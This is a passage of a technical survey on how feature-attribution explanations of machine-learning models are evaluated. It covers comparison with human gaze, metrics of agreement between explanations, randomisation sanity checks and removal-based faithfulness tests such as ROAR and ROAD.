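For text, researchers can use rank correlation to compare attribution scores with how long readers look at each word. Readers tend to skip short, common words and spend longer on long or rare ones, whatever question they are trying to answer. This is reading's equivalent of centre bias, so a baseline built from word length and frequency may already match gaze quite well. A model may also split a word into several tokens, while an eye tracker records the word as a whole, so researchers must choose how to combine the token scores. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives "plot" a single score of 0.25. Adding the token scores gives "unwatchable" 0.4 and ranks it first, but averaging them gives it about 0.13 and ranks "plot" first. Adding favours long words, which readers also look at for longer, so this choice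 can raise agreement with gaze without any change in the model or the explanation method.

### Whether gaze is the right reference

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues expected gaze and attribution maps to differ because gaze records where people take in information, while an attribution map should show what changed a model's output. A radiologist checks many places to confirm that they are normal, but a map should highlight the abnormalities that the model found.

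Their results support this. They also averaged Grad-CAM maps only for the labels that the network judged to be present, which is closer to an explanation of its diagnosis. For the network without gates, this lowered the correlation with gaze from 0.437 to 0.252. The maps matched radiologists' gaze better when they included diseases that the network had ruled out, presumably because radiologists look for those diseases too.

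People may also be poor at finding the evidence in a picture. Poletti and colleagues cite a finding that people can tell real from synthetic images only 61% of the time, whereas their own detectors do far better. When a picture contained a person, participants clicked on that person about 70% of the time, mostly on the face and hands. A detector that relies on faint textures elsewhere would score badly against those clicks even if it classified the pictures correctly.

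A similar doubt applies to the face data. In Stefani and colleagues' comparison, people looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while the convolutional network's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The mouth is reasonable evidence for telling a happy face from a sad one, but the participants were looking at the faces without being asked to make that distinction.

One reply is that explanations are for people. Ayyar and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone is not enough, because a map that users cannot interpret does not help them. This justifies measuring human-likeness alongside faithfulness, but it does not justify using gaze alone, since a map can be easy to interpret and wrong about the model. Ayyar and colleagues measure both, and their own method came first on all four gaze metrics for pictures of Mexican buildings and on all five removal tests.

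Poletti and colleagues make a weaker argument. They do not evaluate faithfulness because, they say, the original papers on the 16 methods had already established it. But faithfulness can vary with the model and the input, and the 16 methods gave some very different maps for the same detector.

Stefani and colleagues say that they only measure how a model differs from people, and do not treat it as better merely because it resembles them. If so, they do not need to justify gaze as a standard, because none of their claims should depend on a high score. But they also conclude that freezing a network's weights improves interpretability, which treats closer agreement with gaze as an improvement.

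The objection is weakest when the question is about human vision. Fel and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues want to know whether networks recognise objects as people do, so human data are the right reference. A mismatch with human maps can also be a useful warning. For example, it would reveal the reliance on watermarks and backgrounds that Linsley and colleagues show in vision transformers. But if the attribution map is inaccurate, the warning may be wrong too.

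## Measuring agreement between two explanations

Human gaze and annotations are uncertain standards for judging an attribution map, so some researchers compare explanations with each other. They compare two methods on the same input, one method on two nearly identical inputs, or one method before and after randomising the model's weights. These comparisons need no human data, but their results still depend on the agreement metric.

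### What data scientists count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-one relied on the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. The sign of a feature's score mattered to 19, the order of the top features to 18, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, to 16. All but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

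Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use the k features with the largest absolute scores. The last column below gives the average result for two unrelated rankings of n features, assuming positive and negative scores are equally likely.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both lists contain | k/n |
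| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain at the same position | 1/n |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | k/2n |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 1/2n |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over the chosen features | 0 |

Comparisons between measures should account for the agreement expected by chance. For one model, which predicts criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the five features that each explanation ranked highest. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Unrelated lists average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues found higher values for feature agreement and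 pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but unrelated rankings would show the same pattern.

They also found that rank agreement falls as k increases. Chance cannot explain this, because the agreement expected by chance is 1/n for every k. The methods must agree more often on the first positions than on later ones.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of measure. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, a Shapley-type method, when both scored image regions. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels. Because the two comparisons involve different methods, feature size may explain only part of the gap.

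### Two correct explanations can disagree

Two accurate explanations can disagree because their methods measure different things. Suppose a model's output is 3x + y, and the input has x = 0.1 and y = 2. The plain gradient scores x higher (3 against 1), because a small change in x affects the output more than the same change in y. Multiplying the gradient by the input scores y higher (2 against 0.3), because y contributes more to this output.

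Krishna and colleagues' results on the defendant data fit this distinction. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input and multiplies by the change in the input. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Two methods can therefore agree or disagree because of how similar their formulas are, so their level of agreement does not by itself show whether either is faithful or wrong.

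### An example with six tokens

Suppose three methods explain a model's output for a text of six tokens:

| Explanation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
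| Pearson correlation | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Each of the two most important tokens gets the same score in X and Y. The other four tokens, which together hold a tenth of the total score, are in reverse order. This reverses 6 of the 15 token pairs, so the Kendall correlation is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. Top-3 agreement also falls, because X and Y rank different near-zero tokens third.

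The problem grows with text length. In a text with two important tokens and 40 near-zero ones, 91% of all pairs contain only near-zero tokens. If two methods agree perfectly on the important tokens but order the rest at random, their Kendall correlation will average about 0.09.

Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness. X and Z have a Pearson correlation of 0.98, even though Z gives token 6 the second-highest score and X ranks it last. This happens because token 1 scores so far above the others that it almost determines the result. A user looking for the two most important tokens would get different answers from X and Z.

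### Replacing Kendall with Pearson

Jain and Wallace (2019) used Kendall correlation to compare a text classifier's attention weights with gradient-based scores and found little agreement. Neely and colleagues (2021) found low Kendall correlations among other explanation methods. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that these low values are partly due to Kendall correlation itself, because it turns tiny differences between unimportant tokens into large differences in rank. They recommend Pearson correlation instead.

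One study compared four explanation methods: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, and a Shapley-based variant of each. It applied them to two kinds of classifier, an LSTM with attention and the transformer DistilBERT, on four text datasets. Whenever two methods did not agree perfectly, their Pearson correlation was higher than their Kendall correlation. For Integrated Gradients and its Shapley-based variant on the LSTM's classifications of film reviews, the Pearson correlation was 0.94 and the Kendall correlation was 0.68.

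Higher values alone do not make Pearson correlation the better measure, because the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, the relationship is:

Kendall = (2/π) × arcsin(Pearson)

For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on a dataset of single sentences, the Pearson correlation was 0.64 and the Kendall correlation was 0.43. The formula converts a Pearson correlation of 0.64 into a Kendall correlation of 0.44, so the difference in scale explains almost the whole gap. On the film reviews, the Pearson correlation was 0.60, which the formula converts into 0.41, but the actual Kendall correlation was only 0.28. The reviews are much longer than single sentences and probably contain many more tokens with near-zero scores, so this larger gap between the converted and actual values supports Jukić and colleagues' explanation.

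The choice of measure also affects their conclusions about training. They tested two changes intended to make a network's internal representations of different words more distinct. "Conicity" penalises representations that all point in similar directions, and "tying" keeps each representation close to its word's original embedding. These are the average correlations between methods for the LSTM:

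| Dataset | Kendall: ordinary | Kendall: conicity | Kendall: tying | Pearson: ordinary | Pearson: conicity | Pearson: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjectivity) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| TREC (question type) | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

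Conicity lowers Kendall correlation but raises Pearson correlation on SUBJ, and does the reverse on IMDB. The two measures also rank conicity and tying differently on SST. Tying improves agreement on both measures for every dataset, including with DistilBERT, so the conclusion that tying helps is more secure.

Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement to judge faithfulness assumes most methods are close to the truth, and that they cannot verify this. The averages for the LSTM also include DeepLIFT and its Shapley-based variant, which agreed perfectly in the ordinary model. Leaving out that pair would lower the ordinary model's Kendall average on SUBJ from 0.52 to 0.42.

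### When order or sign matters

If a program shows users a ranked list of features, a change in the order changes what they see. A loan applicant who reads that salary mattered more than credit score may act on that, even if the two features were almost equally important. A rank measure is the right choice in such cases, but it should cover only the features that the program displays.

A correlation over all features gives no extra weight to those at the top of the list. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the first two features lowers Kendall and Spearman correlation by exactly as much as swapping the last two. The effect of one swap also shrinks as the list gets longer. Swapping two neighbours gives a Kendall correlation of 0.87 with six features but 0.99 with 26. Rank agreement on the displayed features avoids both problems, although it treats a feature that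 moves by one place the same as one that moves by four.

The data scientists' view that scores are not comparable between methods is also a reason to use ranks. This objection is weaker against Pearson correlation than against a direct difference between scores, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by differences in unit and starting point. However, it measures only how linear the relationship between the two sets of scores is.

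Ranking features by the size of their scores discards the sign. If one explanation reverses every sign in another, their Pearson correlation is −1, but their Spearman correlation based on size is 1. A bankruptcy would then count against granting a loan in one explanation and in favor of it in the other. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives one pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 1, and another pair with a Pearson correlation of 1 and very different ranks.

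Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to increase both correlations between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. The training reduced accuracy somewhat, and they suggest that it may make the model behave more like a linear one. Because the training changes the model being explained, the higher agreement does not show how faithful the methods were to the original model.

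### How many features to compare

Any top-k measure also depends on k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) tested six methods on a DistilBERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, and human annotators highlighted about four of them.

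Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method puts in its top k. It gives each of these tokens the share of methods that selected it, then averages the shares. For two methods with feature agreement f, this works out as:

agreement@k = 1/(2 − f)

Two methods with no top tokens in common therefore score 0.5, not 0. For X and Y in the six-token example, feature agreement on the top three tokens is 0.67 and agreement@3 is 0.75, so one paper's feature agreement scores cannot be compared with another's agreement@k scores.

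LIME and Partition SHAP, a Shapley-type method, agreed most closely, especially for small k. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least, but their agreement rose with k. Some increase is inevitable, because two methods must agree completely once k reaches the number of tokens. Kamp and colleagues point out that earlier studies used fixed values of k from 1 to 11, so their conclusions could differ partly because of the k they chose.

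Kamp and colleagues propose letting k vary. Their program selects each token whose score is higher than both neighbouring scores and above the average for the input. It selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. For gradient × input, agreement was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.01 higher than with a fixed k of 4. The rule can never select two neighbouring words, even if both are important, as in "not good".

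### Which methods disagree most

Changing the measure can also change whether the same methods disagree in every model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained up to 100 networks per dataset, varying only the random starting weights. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of explanation methods from most to least similar, then compared the rankings across networks using Kendall correlation.

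On a breast cancer dataset, Müller and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.66 when they ranked the pairs by feature agreement and 0.94 when they used Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two sets of scores. The first result suggests that the pairs with the most disagreement differ considerably from network to network, while the second suggests that they hardly differ. Both averages may be too high because they exclude correlations that were not statistically significant.

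Differences in units may explain much of the stability under Euclidean distance. A method that produces large scores will be far from one that produces small scores in every network, even when both select the same features. Feature agreement doesn't depend on the units, but it is sensitive to small changes around the cut-off at k.

### Small changes to the input

An explanation should not change much when the input changes imperceptibly and the model's prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* how to construct imperceptible changes that keep the predicted label but greatly alter the attribution map. The usual measures of agreement between the original and altered maps are the overlap between their top k pixels and their Spearman or Kendall correlation.

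In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) object that these measures treat a shift of one pixel like a move across the image. In one photograph of a flower, only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed the same after an attack, although the highlighted pixels were still on the flower. Their alternative, LENS, counts a pixel as matched if it lies within a small square window around one of the other map's top pixels. With windows extending two pixels in each direction, 40% or 62% of the top pixels in the flower photograph matched, depending on which map's pixels had the windows.

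They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The next table gives their results for about 500 ImageNet photographs after small random changes to the pixels. DeepLIFT and LRP pass the output back through the network and divide it among the inputs. Grad-SHAP is a Shapley-based variant of Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Top-1,000 overlap: ordinary | Top-1,000 overlap: adversarial | LENS, 3 pixels: ordinary | LENS, 3 pixels: adversarial |
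|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Adversarial training makes explanations more stable for two of the six methods when stability is measured by ordinary overlap, but for four when it is measured by LENS. The two additional methods are Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. The choice of metric can also change how the methods rank. For the adversarially trained network, LRP ranks second on overlap and last on LENS.

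LENS scores also need a chance baseline. A window extending three pixels in each direction covers 49 pixels, and a thousand such windows placed at random would cover about 60% of an image of this size. Unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would therefore score about 0.6, while their ordinary overlap would be 0.02. The chance level is lower when the top pixels cluster, because their windows overlap more, which may be why LRP can score 0.25.

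Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps made before and after a change to the input, and reported that 70% of answers agreed with LENS and 30% with ordinary overlap. However, an answer counted for LENS if the participant found the maps the same, preferred the changed map, or found the maps different but both related to the image. It counted for ordinary overlap only if the participant preferred the original map, so the survey is weak evidence that LENS matches human judgement.

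Earth mover's distance also tolerates small shifts. It measures how far the weight in one map must move to turn that map into the other. If a single highlighted pixel moves by one, two or ten pixels, ordinary overlap is zero each time. LENS with a one-pixel window gives 1, 0 and 0, while earth mover's distance gives 1, 2 and 10. Earth mover's distance needs no window size and distinguishes small shifts from large ones, but it takes longer to calculate and requires non-negative scores with equal totals. LENS uses only the positions of the top pixels, so it also works with negative scores.

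Measures based on order can disagree with those based on values. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) replaced Spearman with Kendall correlation because Kendall gave consistently lower values and matched visual inspection better. Jukić and colleagues later treated low Kendall values as a defect. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) reports that maps with the same total absolute difference from the original can have very different Kendall correlations with it, and proposes cosine similarity as a better guide to Kendall correlation.

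That guide can fail when one score dominates. In the six-token example, the total absolute difference between X and Y is 0.08. Moving 0.04 from token 1 to token 2 in X produces the same total difference without changing the order of the tokens. Cosine similarity with X is 0.998 in both cases, but Kendall correlation with X is 0.20 for Y and 1 for the modified X.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes comparing explanations for inputs that the model treats as similar, instead of inputs altered by an adversarial attack. It argues that attacks make the result depend on the model's robustness as well as on the attribution method.

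### Randomised models

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in which high agreement is a bad sign. They randomised a network's weights step by step, starting with the layers nearest the output, and a method failed if its saliency maps hardly changed.

One of their measures was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. For patches A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the formula is:

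SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of values in the images. The first factor compares the patches' average values, and the second compares their patterns.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that unrelated noise does very well on this test. Suppose two patches have equal means, each has a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.0009. Their SSIM is 0.51 if their correlation is 0.5, but 0.01 if they are unrelated noise. The noise contains no information about either model, but it gets the better score because the test counts low similarity as success.

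Binder and colleagues prove that the same problem affects Spearman correlation and a normalised squared difference, as long as the maps are not negatively correlated, so replacing SSIM with either does not remove the advantage of noisy maps. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why gradient methods do well on the test. When the weights of three image networks were randomised, the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did better than Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method. In a removal test on the original networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than those three methods.

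How researchers rescale the maps can also affect measured agreement. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, so doubling that value halves all the others after rescaling. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the average squared score, which depends less on any single pixel. Neither method affects Spearman correlation, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order.

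Removing the signs from scores can change which methods pass a randomisation test. According to Binder and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues used absolute scores, and Integrated Gradients failed. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that it passes when the scores keep their signs. Suppose four pixels have scores of 2, −1, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −2, 1, 2 and −1 afterwards. The first two pixels now count in the opposite direction, but the absolute scores are identical and have a correlation of 1. The signed scores have a correlation of 0.

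Other researchers have questioned the conditions of the test. According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some methods failed because of the task Adebayo and colleagues chose, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) found that results change with the model and task.

Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should sometimes remain similar, because randomising the later layers does not change everything. For example, if the earlier layers don't respond to a uniform area of water or grass, that area cannot affect the output, whatever the later weights are. In some networks, skip connections also carry information around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

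Strong signals also tend to remain influential when weights are random. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of equal size, the weaker group contributes more in at most about 3% of cases where the stronger group's contribution is positive. Beyond a certain point, a larger change in the map may therefore mean more noise rather than greater faithfulness.

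Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Even this narrower use requires deciding how much change is enough, and a method can pass or fail depending on whether the scores keep their signs.

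## Measuring faithfulness by removing input features

Agreement between two explanations does not show whether either is right about the model. A removal test checks an explanation against the model's outputs when the top-ranked features are deleted or only those features are kept. The tester must choose which features to remove together, what to replace them with and how to turn the outputs into one number, and each choice can reverse the ranking of explanations.

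### Deletion and insertion curves

For a deletion curve, a program removes features in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the score of the originally predicted class after each step. If the map found the right features, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the features in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. For an input x with d features, where s is the model's score for the class:

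deletion area = (1/d) × Σ s(x without the top k features), summed over k = 1 to d

insertion area = (1/d) × Σ s(x with only the top k features), summed over k = 1 to d

The deletion test is also known as pixel flipping, its name in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025).

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two similar metrics for text in 2020. They apply to a set R of words that an explanation selects:

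comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should keep the score near its original value. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average both over every possible size of R. If averaged comprehensiveness and the deletion area are computed by removing words in the same way, they rank explanations of any one text identically, so reporting both provides only one measurement.

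### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Two other metrics treat the scores in an attribution map as predictions of how much the output will change. With φⱼ as the score of feature j:

faithfulness correlation = r(s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φⱼ over the features j in S), taken over random sets S of a fixed size

infidelity = average of (Σ φⱼ × Iⱼ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², taken over random changes I to the input

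Here r is Pearson correlation, and Iⱼ is the amount subtracted from feature j. If features are coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the first sum in the infidelity formula is the total score of the removed features. Infidelity is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

### Order or size

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. They sharpened a Score-CAM map step by step without changing the order of its values. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had the same areas under the deletion and insertion curves. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores when it is used to evaluate a predicted fixation map.

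Like NSS, faithfulness correlation stays the same when every score is multiplied by a positive number. It also stays the same when a constant is added to every score, because the sets of removed features are all the same size. Infidelity changes in both cases.

| Metric | Better score | What it uses | Changes to the map that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | order | any change that preserves order |
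| Insertion area | higher | order | any change that preserves order |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | order | any change that preserves order |
| Sufficiency | lower | order | any change that preserves order |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | size | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| Infidelity | lower | size | none in general |

Gomez and colleagues added deletion correlation, a metric that uses the size of the saliency scores. It is the Pearson correlation between each region's saliency score and the drop in the class score when that region is masked. They tested it on a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. RISE, one of the methods in the table, masks random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

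| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area | Deletion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Score-CAM | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| RISE | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

A different method scores best on each metric. RISE is next to last on both area metrics but far ahead on deletion correlation, so it is better at scoring regions in proportion to their effect than at finding the regions that matter most.

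### A reversal caused by redundancy

Suppose a model outputs a score of 0.9 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and adds 0.1 if feature 3 is present, so the score is 1 when all three are present. One explanation names feature 1 and another names feature 3.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
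|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency favors {1} because feature 1 alone preserves most of the score. Comprehensiveness favors {3} because feature 2 compensates when feature 1 is removed. Both results are correct. Because features 1 and 2 are redundant, feature 1 can be enough to produce the output without the output depending on it. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful, where deleting any one adjective may not change the model's prediction.

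Ranking all the features does not remove the conflict:

| Order of importance | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The best position for feature 2 is last under insertion, because it adds nothing once feature 1 is present, but second under deletion, because the score collapses only when both features are removed.

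Changing the number of features removed at a time can even reverse how faithfulness correlation ranks two maps. Suppose one map gives the three features scores of 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0 and 1. If the program removes one feature at a time, the first map has a correlation of −1 and the second a correlation of 1. If it removes two at a time, these correlations swap.

### Fill-in values

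Most image models need a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.4 and 0.9, and the model's score is three times the first plus the second. Replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 1.2, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9. With dark grey (0.3), the drops are 0.3 and 0.6. The first pixel therefore matters more than the second when the replacement is black, but less when it is dark grey.

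Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, such as what an absent feature means and which reference input to use. A method that uses a black image as its reference may therefore have an advantage in a test that replaces removed pixels with black.

It is less clear how often the fill-in value changes a ranking. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, report that pixel-flipping benchmarks give contradictory rankings. They attribute this to the many ways of filling in removed pixels, from the mean colour to patches generated by an image model, and say that competing removal orders make the disagreement worse.

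Other researchers found more stable results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared three explanation methods on one classifier, replacing removed features with noise, black or blur. Each method's score was its insertion area minus its deletion area. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but the first method's lead over the second varied from 0.06 with blur to 0.20 with black. The three methods' scores were far apart, so this result is weak evidence about methods with similar scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also found consistent trends across several fill-in values.

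### Patch size and removal order

Patch size affects which features look important, because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. If features 1 and 2 in the three-feature model are neighbouring pixels, removing one pixel at a time makes feature 3 look like the only one that matters. Removing a patch that covers both lowers the score by 0.9, so the patch looks far more important than feature 3.

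Tests remove patches of different sizes. Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels, while Gomez and colleagues' program removes the area under one cell of the attribution map at a time, so a coarse map is tested with larger patches than a fine one.

A test can also remove the least important features first. This keeps the top features until the end, so the test resembles insertion and sufficiency, whereas removing the most important features first resembles comprehensiveness. When features are redundant, changing the removal order can therefore reverse a ranking of explanations, even with the same patches and fill-in value.

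### Inputs unlike the training data

An image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in a normal training set. Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of masked, partly blurred and ordinary bird photographs. Masking 40% of the image was enough to move the representations far from those of the ordinary photographs. Blurring moved them less.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

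### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR (remove and retrain), includes this second step. It replaces each image's top-ranked pixels in both the training and test sets, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, with five training runs for each setting.

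The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation seemed to work when tested without retraining the model. After retraining, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random.

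One test of ROAR used artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking put those four last. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this ranking seem to identify important features. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features were removed.

But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the other twelve to estimate and subtract it, so the original model probably did rely on those twelve. ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which can differ from what the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is gone.

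### When the shape of the hole gives away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good explanation highlights the object. Removing the highlighted pixels then leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

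Rong and colleagues write this in terms of information. If C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the filled image:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the filled image, which limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. With a single fill colour, anyone can recover the mask from the filled image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask contributes to the left side.

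The effect was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only masks, with no image content, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given full images.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. This makes the removed pixels much harder to detect. The table ranks Integrated Gradients (IG) and three of its variants from best to worst after retraining.

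| Fill-in value | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | IG, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Estimated from neighbours | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad ranked last in one removal order and first in the other when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but first in both when they were replaced with estimated values. Across eight explanation methods, using estimated values raised the Spearman correlation between the rankings from the two orders from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were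 removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Agreement between the two orders does not prove that the ranking is right. In the three-feature model, an accurate test should give different results for the two orders. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than at finding relevant ones. ROAD also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as applicable only to images.

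### Blur can raise the score

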